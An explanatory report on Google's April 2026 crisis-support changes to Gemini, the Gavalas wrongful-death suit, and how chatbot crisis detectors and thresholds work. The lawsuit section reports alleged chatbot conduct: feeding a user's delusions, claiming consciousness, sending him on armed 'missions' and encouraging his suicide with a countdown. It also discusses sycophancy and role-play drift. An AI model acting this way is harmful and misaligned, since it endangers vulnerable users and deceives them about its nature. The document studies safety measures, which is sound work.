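# Google's April 2026 crisis support features for Gemini

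## What Google announced in April 2026

Hundreds of millions of people use Gemini, Google's chatbot, and some of them talk to it about how they feel. On April 7, 2026, Google announced changes to what happens in Gemini when a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. Five weeks earlier, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide at 36, had sued the company, alleging that the chatbot coached his son towards his death.

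The announcement was a blog post. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, set out Google's measures under four headings: access to crisis support inside Gemini, money for crisis hotlines, the way Gemini replies to people in acute distress, and protections for younger users. (Megan Jones Bell is Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health. Laurie Richardson is its vice president for trust and safety.)

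Only the first two headings cover anything the two executives call new. The first covers a "one-touch" hotline card, for conversations that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a redesign of an older panel titled "Help is available". Under the second, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, promises $30 million over three years to hotlines around the world and a larger partnership with ReflexAI, whose software trains crisis-line staff and volunteers.

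The text under the third heading is mostly in the past tense. Jones Bell and Richardson write that Google has "trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs" and has been training it to help recognize acute situations, but they give no dates. 9to5Google's *Google updates Gemini to improve mental health responses* described the training as under way, while EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* said the models "will be trained". Nobody outside Google can tell from the post whether a user who opened Gemini on April 8 got a model that replied differently from the one in March, or the same model with a new card next to it.

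The protections for minors predate the announcement, since Google's post calls them "existing". They include guardrails against Gemini acting as a companion or claiming to be human. EMARKETER nevertheless reported them as an update, and CTV News described the rule against acting as a companion as though it covered everyone. CTV's error matters because Google lists these protections only for minors, and Gavalas was an adult.

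### Two levels of response

The post describes two levels of panel. Gemini shows the lower-level one, the "Help is available" module, when a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health. A question about how to tell grief from depression might bring it up. Gemini shows the higher-level one, the hotline card, when a conversation "indicates a potential crisis related to suicide or self-harm", as Jones Bell and Richardson put it. The card lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis hotline, or open its website, and the option to reach help stays available for the rest of the conversation.

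Several reports conflated the module with the one-touch card. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* described a single redesigned hotline module. EMARKETER reported that the card appears whenever a user might need mental health support, but that is the trigger for the module. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) clearly distinguished the two, explaining that the module is for conversations where mental health comes up without signs of an immediate crisis.

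According to The Verge's *Gemini is making it faster for distressed users to reach mental health*, Gemini already showed a "Help is available" module in potential suicide crises before April, so the update was "really more of a redesign". If that is right, one panel used to serve both urgent and less urgent cases, and Google has now given the urgent ones a separate, simpler screen. The post is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Jones Bell and Richardson call the module "redesigned" and the card "new".

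Google can show the module of general information often, because an unnecessary one does the user little harm. The card treats the conversation as an emergency, so showing it presumably requires stronger evidence. A person who sounds hopeless but has not mentioned suicide might see the module, the card or nothing, depending on thresholds that Google has not published.

### What Gemini is and how it produces a reply

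Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, a figure The Decoder dates to February 2026. This was the last official count before the announcement. The number had reached 950 million by July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, put it above one billion on October 28, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). With this many users, even rare events affect many people. If one user in ten thousand were in a suicidal crisis in a given month (a made-up rate, for scale only), that would have been about 75,000 people in February and 100,000 by the end of October.

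The Gemini app uses a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from text (trillions of words, according to Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ*). When a user sends a message, the app passes the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, usually with standing instructions from the company that the user does not see. The model computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

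The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Google compares it to working memory and has advertised a window of 2 million tokens, enough to summarize about 3,000 pages. A very long conversation can therefore fit inside it, and all of that conversation affects the next reply. This is useful for a task like a tax return, but after several hundred messages of a love story or a conspiracy, it also makes the model likely to continue the story, whatever state the user is in by then.

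A company can change a model's replies by training it further. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a broad mass of text, which Google takes from publicly available sources and filters for quality and safety, according to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings of good and bad replies to make the preferred kind more likely. Post-training affects every conversation, including ones that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't completely rule out any reply, and Google describes getting language models to give the intended types of response consistently as "challenging". Google's report that it has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs therefore means that Gemini is less likely to do so, though it still might.

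The alternative is to build something around the model. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can label the conversation "possible crisis" or "no crisis". If the label is "possible crisis", the app shows a card. Because people wrote the card in advance, the phone number is always correct and the wording doesn't change as the conversation goes on. But the card appears only if the classifier detects the crisis, and it doesn't change the chatbot's reply, so a correct hotline number can appear on the same screen as a reply that feeds a delusion. Google responded to the Gavalas suit by saying that Gemini "referred the individual to a crisis hotline many times" (the statement appears in Engadget). Those referrals don't by themselves contradict the father's allegation about what else the chatbot told his son.

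The April measures use both approaches. Google added the hotline card to the screen and addressed false beliefs through training. Detection could use either approach. Jones Bell and Richardson write only that Google has been training the model "to help recognize" acute situations. The word "help" is consistent with a separate classifier but doesn't establish that there is one.

### What a crisis hotline is

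The card leads to a crisis hotline, where trained people answer calls, texts or chats from people in distress. The main one in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. It is a network of more than 200 local centers that received over 8 million contacts in 2025 by call, text, chat and videophone for sign language, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use services, which funds it. Calls made up 15.8 million of the 23.3 million contacts between the launch of the 988 number in July 2022 and early 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*.

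The counselors talk with the person in the moment, but the help available afterward depends on where the person lives. SAMHSA's longer-term vision for 988 is to link people to local care where they need it, such as a mobile crisis team that comes to them or a center where they can stay until they are stable. KFF warns that this local capacity may become harder to sustain as demand grows and state money tightens. Google can show the number to more people but cannot control the help they then receive, which is presumably part of the reason for the $30 million.

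Hotlines are also national or regional, so a card that works in Ohio won't help someone in Lithuania unless Google lists a different service there. Google has already partly solved this problem in Search, where it shows links to hotlines "in dozens of countries and languages" with help from partners such as ThroughLine. Google says on a support page that this information appears only where it has partnerships with recognized services.

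### What Google did not disclose

Jones Bell and Richardson name no countries or languages for the Gemini features, and 988 was the only service reporters could identify from the announcement. They also don't specify which products they mean by "Gemini", which is the name of both an app and the family of models that Google builds into other products. One of those products is AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google counts its users separately, and it had itself passed one billion monthly users by July 2026. It is unclear from the post whether the hotline card would appear if a person in crisis were using AI Mode instead of the app.

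The larger gap is in the post's account of detection, which both panels depend on. The post does not explain what the system looks for, whether it judges single messages or whole conversations, or whether a human ever reviews a case. It does not give the share of real crises that the system misses or the share of alerts that are false alarms, and it reports no tests from before or after the change. It also does not name the "clinical experts" who helped develop the module or their institutions. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026) noted that Google offered no further details on the training against false beliefs.

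Asking Gemini will not fill these gaps. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it carries out particular functions.

The post also doesn't mention any lawsuit. Engadget called the Gavalas case "the elephant in the room". A company being sued has obvious reasons not to discuss the case, so the omission is weak evidence about why Google acted when it did. The timing is somewhat better evidence, since Google had promised to improve Gemini's safeguards when the father sued. There is also a precedent. According to Insurance Journal, Google had earlier added information from health institutions to its search engine and YouTube after those services came under scrutiny.

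### First reactions

Early commentary treated the update as overdue and rather ordinary. Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) compared it with what competitors already had. The year before, OpenAI had reworked how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations, and Anthropic's Claude already offered a list of resources to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. According to the article, tech companies know they need to "play defense".

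The most pointed questions came from two academics interviewed for KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, thought the guardrails were obviously necessary and that companies could have anticipated some of the harms. She partly blamed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which a hotline card doesn't fix because the fault is in the replies themselves. She also complained that, in the industry generally, the people who study these problems are often "not part of the process". Google can answer that a clinical director signed its post, but that answer is weak while the outside experts remain anonymous.

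Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, wanted proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines, and asked who is "actually making the decision when the crisis pops up". Taken literally, the question is about who at Google chose what counts as a potential crisis and set the level of confidence required before the system acts. Google's post doesn't show whether clinicians made that choice on good evidence or engineers made it to keep complaints down.

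EMARKETER, a market research firm, described the same weakness in practical terms. Crisis tools do not help when the system fails to recognize that a situation needs them, and no single fix guarantees that a general-purpose chatbot will always notice. Among other things, the firm recommended that companies end conversations at the first sign of potential harm. According to CTV News, the Gavalas suit similarly asks that Google be required to program its AI to end conversations involving self-harm. Google's card instead stays available for the rest of the conversation, which assumes that the conversation will continue and makes Gemini's later replies important.

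## The death of Jonathan Gavalas and the suit against Google

Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a hotline, but their conversation continued, and his father's lawsuit is about what else the chatbot wrote to him. Nearly everything public about the case comes from the complaint and the chat log. The complaint contains allegations by the father's lawyers that no court has tested. Joel Gavalas found the chat log on his son's computer about two weeks after the death, and it ran to 2,000 printed pages. Jargon (2026), in *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, reported on both for the Wall Street Journal and interviewed the father.

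### August to October 2025

Gavalas lived in Jupiter, Florida, and ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. His father knew of no mental health problems, though Gavalas was estranged from his wife. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025, at first for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). He also talked to it about his marriage. Gemini replied sympathetically in the transcripts Jargon reviewed, and nothing in her account of those first exchanges looks alarming.

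Gavalas then turned on Gemini Live, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, and told it, "You're way too real." He also upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose "affective dialog" feature detects and responds to emotion in a user's voice. The family dates the shift in Gemini's tone to Gemini Live, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, a volunteer-style summary of the complaint that contains some errors, dates it to the upgrade. Both changes seem to have come in August, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with the full log.

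Speaking to Gemini aloud may have played a part. Google has said that people have longer conversations with Gemini when they speak to it, and Jargon cites researchers in Germany and Denmark who think that voice may further blur the line between chatbots and humans. The researchers were theorizing about users in general, though, and didn't study Gavalas. At the peak of his use, he and Gemini exchanged more than 1,000 messages in a single day, according to NDTV's summary of a later Journal analysis of the log.

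The relationship became romantic. Gemini called Gavalas its husband and "my king", and he called it Xia. The complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, alleges that Gemini spoke as though it were influencing real events, such as deflecting asteroids from Earth, and took on a persona that Gavalas "had never requested or initiated". A Google spokesperson described the conversations as part of a long fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*.

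Who started the fiction matters because a story that a user starts and sustains looks less like a product defect. Published accounts suggest that Gavalas contributed much of the romance and Gemini much of the plot. Jargon reports that Gavalas chose the name Xia for the chatbot, whereas AI Law Wiki reports that the chatbot named itself. According to NDTV, the conversations moved from everyday topics to science fiction and AI consciousness, and then to a role-play in which Gemini cast Gavalas as a spy helping it navigate the human world. When he expressed romantic feelings, Gemini responded in kind.

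Even if his exchanges with Gemini began as a game, Gavalas stopped treating them as one. In late September he suddenly quit the company he had built with his father, Joel. He had once told Joel that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which Joel found odd but not alarming. He had also asked Gemini about its guardrails, and it told him there were safeguards to keep their conversations "safe and respectful".

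By then, according to the suit, Gemini was sending him on "missions" to obtain a robotic body for it. It suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he couldn't trust his own father. On September 29 he went to a storage area near Miami International Airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini had allegedly told him to leave no witnesses. No truck came. (In Jargon's account, it was Gavalas himself who told the chatbot about the trip.)

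On October 1, Gemini gave him a door code for one last mission, to fetch a medical mannequin from the same facility. When the code didn't work, he might have seen that the story was false, but Gemini told him that the mission had been compromised and that he should withdraw. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, points out that the addresses were real, and says that if Gavalas had found no building there, he might have realized he was living in a fantasy.

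With no body available to it, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that they could be together only if he left his own and became a digital being. It set a countdown. He said repeatedly that he was afraid, and he worried about what his death would do to his family. In the transcripts, Gemini agreed that the truth would be cruel to them and suggested that he leave notes and videos saying he had found a new purpose. Gavalas died by suicide on October 2, 2025, about two months after he first opened the app. When he stopped answering his parents, they went to his house and found him there.

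It is unclear how much Gemini contributed to Gavalas's death. His marriage was failing, and people with no documented history of mental illness sometimes become delusional. But according to the accounts of the log published so far, Gemini supplied or endorsed all of the specific beliefs he acted on in his last week, which were about a truck, a mannequin and a digital afterlife.

### Three accounts of the safeguards

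The father, Google and the Journal have each described what Gemini's safeguards did during those two months, and the descriptions sound incompatible.

According to AI Law Wiki, the father's complaint alleges that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, and that no intervention followed. The complaint also reportedly alleges that Gemini never referred him to a hotline.

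Google's version is in Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, which is five short paragraphs long. The company writes that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are "not perfect", and that in this case Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and pointed him to a hotline "many times". It gives no number or dates, and it doesn't mention the flags. (Edelson told O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, that "not perfect" was what you say after giving someone the wrong recipe for kung pao chicken.)

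The Journal's account is the most useful of the three because it comes from the log and the newspaper is not a party to the case. Jargon's first report, published on the day of the filing, described Gemini reminding Gavalas several times that it was a large language model engaged in fictional role-play, and at times trying to end the conversation. In the final conversation, it told him a couple of times to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline. According to NDTV, the Journal later analyzed the whole log of more than 4,700 messages and found that Gemini had tried to intervene at least 12 times. The newspaper reportedly counted seven mentions of a hotline, one of them after he had died.

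The three accounts contradict each other on whether Gemini referred Gavalas to a hotline. If the complaint says that Gemini made no referral, the transcripts show that it is wrong, unless the lawyers mean something narrower, such as that Google's software never made a referral of its own, separate from the model's replies. O'Brien also reports, without attributing it to Google, that Gemini tried to refer Gavalas to a help line. Google's account is better supported on this point, although "many times" is a generous description of six mentions during his life in a log of that size.

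The allegation about the flags can be true even if everything in Google's statement is true. A flag is a label that software attaches to a message or an account. The company decides what a flag triggers, which could be a panel on the screen, a change in the model's instructions, a review by an employee or nothing. Gemini could have mentioned a hotline in its replies while nobody looked at the 38 flags. Edelson told O'Brien that it wasn't clear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations, and Google didn't address this in its statement.

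Thirty-eight flags in about 4,700 messages is roughly one for every 125, assuming that each flag marks a single message. If that number is right, Google's system did not miss the danger altogether. The failure would then lie in what Google had arranged to happen after a flag, and a more sensitive detector would not have fixed it. But "sensitive query" could be a broad label that huge numbers of harmless accounts collect, in which case a reviewer could learn very little from 38 of them. Only Google can say how common such flags are and how many of the 38 came in the last days.

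The reminders that Gemini was an AI are also compatible with the father's account. Gavalas knew that he was talking to an AI, but according to Edelson he believed it was sentient, and the complaint alleges that Gemini had told him so. Reminding him that Gemini was an AI would not contradict that belief. The log also contains statements that do contradict it, such as that Gemini is a language model and the conversation is fictional role-play, so Google could have made a stronger claim than the one in its statement. But NDTV writes that these moments caused Gavalas distress and panic, that he quickly steered the conversation back into the fantasy, and that Gemini often followed.

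There were at least 12 interventions in 4,700 messages, or about one in every 390, and the love story resumed after each of them until the end. On October 2, the last day, Gemini referred him to a hotline, but earlier that day it had written approvingly about what he was going to do. Counts of referrals or flags don't show this. To judge the safeguards, one would need to see what Gemini wrote just after each intervention. Why a chatbot slides back into a long role-play is a general question about model behavior that also comes up in other cases.

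Google writes that its safeguards guide users to professional help "when they express distress or raise the prospect of self-harm". In the father's account, however, Gemini was the one to raise self-harm, describing it in the story's terms as a transfer to a digital world. A safeguard that depends on the user mentioning suicide could easily respond late in such a conversation. Gavalas did eventually write plainly about dying, which may be why the hotline referrals Jargon describes came, by her account, in the final conversation.

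### What the father claims and asks for

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on March 4, 2026, in the federal court in San Jose, California, as the representative of his son's estate. The suit appears to be the first wrongful death case over Gemini. Edelson's own firm had already brought one over a chatbot against OpenAI in August 2025, so AI Law Wiki is wrong to call the Gavalas suit the first over a chatbot.

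The claims against Google are product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Product liability is legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or missing warnings, and the alleged defect here is in Gemini's design. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A wrongful death claim lets survivors or an estate recover damages for a death caused by someone else's wrongdoing.

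The central accusation about Gemini's design concerns Google's motive. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that Google built Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" in order to dominate the market, and that it failed to put appropriate safety measures in place although Gavalas had shown signs of suicidal ideation. The chat log gives some support to the allegation about safety, but it can't prove what people at Google intended. Internal documents might, if the case gets far enough for the father's lawyers to demand them. Google may instead have set out to make a pleasant, expressive voice assistant without thinking hard enough about who might fall in love with it, which would fit negligence better than a deliberate strategy.

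The father wants monetary damages, punitive damages and a court order requiring Google to add suicide safety features to Gemini. One feature would make the chatbot end conversations that involve self-harm, CTV News reported.

Google's April announcement only partly overlaps with these demands. It adds a safety feature around suicide, the hotline card, which might have helped Gavalas. He was frightened on the last day and could have reached a counselor with one tap instead of copying a number out of a reply. But he had the number and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't use it. The card also works less well for someone who is talking to Gemini aloud and may not be looking at his phone.

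Google did not announce that Gemini would end conversations. In the log, Gemini tried at times to end the conversation, but a user can reply to a chatbot's goodbye like any other message. To end the exchange, the app would have to close the chat or refuse further input, which may be why the father's lawyers want this built into the software. However, a person in crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and Google may have had such concerns in mind when it kept the card available for the rest of the conversation.

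The training against reinforcing false beliefs most directly addresses what allegedly went wrong. If it works, Gemini should now disagree with a user who thinks his chatbot is being held captive in a Miami warehouse, and should keep disagreeing as the conversation continues. Google hasn't published any test of this on a conversation thousands of messages long.

The largest gap is in the rules on personas, which cover only minors. Even the rule against claiming to be human would not have covered what Xia allegedly said, because according to the complaint it claimed to be a conscious machine. Nothing in the April post indicates that a person at Google would now review an account that collects 38 flags.

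Google described its $30 million for crisis hotlines as unrelated to the lawsuit, according to AI Law Wiki, though NDTV and other outlets reported the funding as part of the aftermath.

### Where the case stands

In May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argued that the complaint is framed around design but is really about the chatbot's output. It said product liability law was made for tangible products, and that applying it to ideas and their effect on listeners would raise difficult questions under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

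In July Google replied to the father's opposition brief. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarizes Google's argument that nobody can bring this kind of claim over a "hazard" that consists of words exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, or over "editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond". The second part appears to be aimed at allegations like the one about the flags. Failing to act on 38 flags doesn't look much like speech, and it is probably the father's best answer to the charge that he is suing over words. But if letting a conversation go on is itself an editorial judgment, Google can claim the same protection for not intervening as for Gemini's replies.

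In deciding a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the dispute over hotline referrals and flags plays almost no part at this stage. If the case proceeds, the two sides will have to exchange evidence, and the father's lawyers could ask for Google's records of what each flag meant and who, if anyone, saw it. A dismissal could keep those records private permanently, although judges often let plaintiffs amend their complaints.

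By early December 2026, nine months after the father sued, no outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the motion or a trial date.

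## How a chatbot detects a user in crisis

If Jonathan Gavalas's account was flagged 38 times, as the complaint alleges, a program at Google was classifying what he wrote. Google has not described that program, but the general method is public because other developers have published more about their own systems and researchers have tested several detectors.

In outline, the system takes in text and assesses it for signs of a crisis. If the assessment crosses a threshold, the system triggers a response.

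### What the detector takes in

The simplest detector scores one message at a time. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), reports that all the companies it discusses have at least this kind of filter. A detector can also use the whole conversation, the user's earlier conversations or the account's history.

Earlier messages and past chats help because short messages are ambiguous. "I can't do this anymore" could be about a spreadsheet, but it suggests a risk of suicide if the user wrote forty messages earlier that his children would be better off without him. A past suicide attempt is among the strongest predictors of suicide that clinicians have, and a user may have mentioned it only in a chat months ago, or never. But to use this context, a company has to store and analyze more private material, and Saltz and Leibowicz point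 out that chatbot users lack the legal protections that patients have.

To handle speech, a detector built for text needs a transcript, which may contain errors and leaves out the sound of someone crying. The version of Gemini that Gavalas used could pick up tone, but Google hasn't said whether its crisis detection uses tone.

### The model, a classifier or both

The chatbot's own model can detect a crisis. It already has the conversation in its context window, and developers can train it to respond to signs of suicidal thinking with a hotline number. This is the only method that Jones Bell and Richardson describe for Gemini. Its weakness is that the same model may also be playing a role, such as the user's loving wife. If a long role-play has made the model's replies depart from its intended behavior, the model is probably also worse at judging the user's condition.

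Anthropic's December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a separate classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai but doesn't take part in them. When it detects possible suicidal thinking, a banner appears with ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find services in the user's country. According to a protocol Anthropic has also published, the system is also meant to respond when a user wants to help someone else in distress or is writing fiction with suicide as a major theme, so the banner doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks the user is suicidal.

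Anthropic has not published how often the classifier misses a crisis or raises a false alarm. The percentages in its post are for Claude's replies. Its newest models at the time replied appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, provides some outside evidence on detection. It found that Claude brought up crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis, though testers tend to do so rather plainly.

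The most detailed public description of a crisis detector is for Ash, a mental health chatbot that is a much smaller product than Gemini. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two independent systems in Ash. The chat model looks for signs of risk and can give a hotline number in its replies. A separate classifier checks the user's messages in two stages. The first stage converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. If it confirms a risk, a banner appears, and the company's software monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

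Cost is one reason to build a detector in two stages. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) used a language model to rate Reddit posts for suicide risk, at about $1.05 per thousand posts. At that price, checking every message on a hypothetical service that handles a billion a day would cost about a million dollars a day.

The Ash study also shows why a company might want both systems. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. They found 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chat model had given the user crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which were about self-harm.

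The audit used another language model, the "judge", to find suspicious conversations. Of those the judge flagged, the classifier had caught 456 and missed 80 real cases. Even if all 456 were real cases too, the classifier missed about one in seven, which is a lot. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't trigger, but the chat model had the explanation in its context and offered help.

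The evidence that Gemini also has a separate filter is weak. Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared companies' public policies in February 2026, list a safety filter for "dangerous" content and write that when a prompt is flagged as probably about suicide or self-harm, Gemini points to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. That seems inconsistent with the Gavalas log, in which the conversation continued. Their source is Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, whose current version covers only what Gemini should not produce, such as instructions for suicide. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions using automated systems and human review to detect misuse, which might include asking for such instructions but presumably not merely sounding hopeless.

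### Where to set the threshold

A classifier often produces a score instead of a yes or no. OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers can use to screen text, gives each message a self-harm score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an action. A lower threshold catches more people in crisis but also flags more people who are not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff between recall, the fraction of real cases the system detects, and precision, the fraction of its alarms that are right. To get useful recall, the company writes, "we have to tolerate some false positives".

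Practical limits can decide the matter. In the Ash audit, the judge assessed every conversation four times. For the September 2025 batch, psychologists read each conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. That gave them 276 conversations, of which 45 were real cases. For December the researchers required three flags out of four, which left 68 conversations to read and 35 real cases. They tightened the rule because the psychologists could not sustain the September workload. (They also checked the September conversations with only one or two flags and found nobody who had gone without crisis resources, so the stricter rule may have cost little.)

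A legislature could also set a threshold. In April, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarized a state bill that would force a companion chatbot to pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. The rule is easy to check, but someone still has to decide what makes an expression credible.

One threshold also can't distinguish degrees of danger. Someone who wishes not to exist but has no plan needs a conversation and some follow-up, while someone with a plan and the means needs to be seen the same day. Google's two panels make this distinction crudely. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether detectors can make finer distinctions, using 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score of 0.860.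 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) When it had to tell all four levels apart, its average F1 was only 0.395, largely because it put too many posts in the most severe level, including 21 of the 54 that expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan.

General-purpose language models did better when they had instructions written by a psychiatrist. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.562, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.508 and 0.526 depending on how the instructions were worded. The comparison somewhat favors these models because the same psychiatrist wrote the instructions and labeled the posts. Even with that advantage, Gemini chose the right level only a little more than half the time.

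### How rare a crisis is

The base rate, or share of users in crisis, matters as much as the quality of the detector. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues put that share at more than 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages in a given week contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

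A detector produced these numbers, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. A detector that wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand would add about 1,000 people to a true count of 1,500 per million. The estimate also leaves out users who are suicidal but don't write about it.

Google has published no comparable estimate for Gemini, though it could probably produce one. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that the nonprofit Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a study in which labs scanned a week of users' chats and shared anonymized patterns.

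ChatGPT's rate of 0.15% can still serve as an example. At that rate, 1,500 of 1,000,000 users would be in crisis. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (assumed figures that describe no real product), it would raise 1,350 correct alarms and miss 150 people. It would also raise 9,985 false alarms among the other 998,500 users, so about 12% of its 11,335 alarms would be right.

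If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of crises caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises the share of correct alarms from 12% to about 57%. Catching everyone in crisis while leaving the false alarm rate at 1% would raise that share only to 13%. The 57% figure is somewhat optimistic, since a developer who reduces false alarms by raising the detection threshold will normally catch fewer than 90% of crises.

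These rates are per user, and a detector that scores messages individually can misclassify the same person many times. If someone sends 100 messages in a week and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

A detector may be accurate enough for showing a hotline card even if only 12% of the people it flags are in crisis. The card lets 1,350 people in crisis reach a counselor with one tap, and most of the nearly 10,000 people who don't need it scroll past. An unneeded card does little harm, though users would learn to ignore the cards if they saw too many needless ones.

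If every alarm sent a message to a parent or spouse, the system would wrongly tell roughly seven families that someone they love may be suicidal for every one it told correctly. It would also reveal private conversations, sometimes to the person the user was writing about. Krishnan and colleagues warn that over-response can deter people from seeking help later. A company that sends such alerts therefore needs far stronger evidence, or people to check the alarms first. Checking is a big job at this scale, and OpenAI's small review team already cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Google may soon face the same problem, because it appears to be building self-harm alerts for parents, according to a November report, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026).

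### How accurate real detectors are

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the test. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool and a filter made by Verily, the health company that employed most of them. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them involving a crisis such as abuse, psychosis or suicide, and then 794 human-written messages from a safety dataset focused on suicide and self-harm. The last column below applies the worked example's arithmetic to their results, treating each message as one user.

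| Detector | Test messages | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | Simulated | 99.0% | 0.8% | about 16% |
| Verily filter | Human-written | 98.2% | 14.1% | about 1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Simulated | 41.9% | 0.1% | about 39% |
| OpenAI moderation | Human-written | 88.2% | 10.1% | about 1% |

The simulated test made crises easy to distinguish from harmless messages. Its harmless messages were about things like insurance and booking appointments, which hardly anyone would mistake for a crisis, and 91% of its crisis messages were explicit. The harmless messages in the human-written set probably sounded much more like real crises. Most of what people type into Gemini is presumably closer to the insurance questions, so a deployed detector might do better than 1%. The 39% is also uncertain, because it rests on a single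 false alarm in 900 messages. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people need to check them.

The Ash audit confirms this on real conversations. Clinicians read 600 chosen at random and found that six, or 1%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so only about half of its flags were correct, even though it had cleared more than 99% of the harmless conversations. Six cases are far too few to show that it would catch everyone in crisis.

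Gemini recognized risk well in at least one test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public chatbots in simulated 20-turn conversations between May and July 2026, after Google's April changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the risk in 100% of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of those in which the user had a plan. The corresponding rates were 100% and 76.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, and at least 98% in both cases for GPT-5.5.

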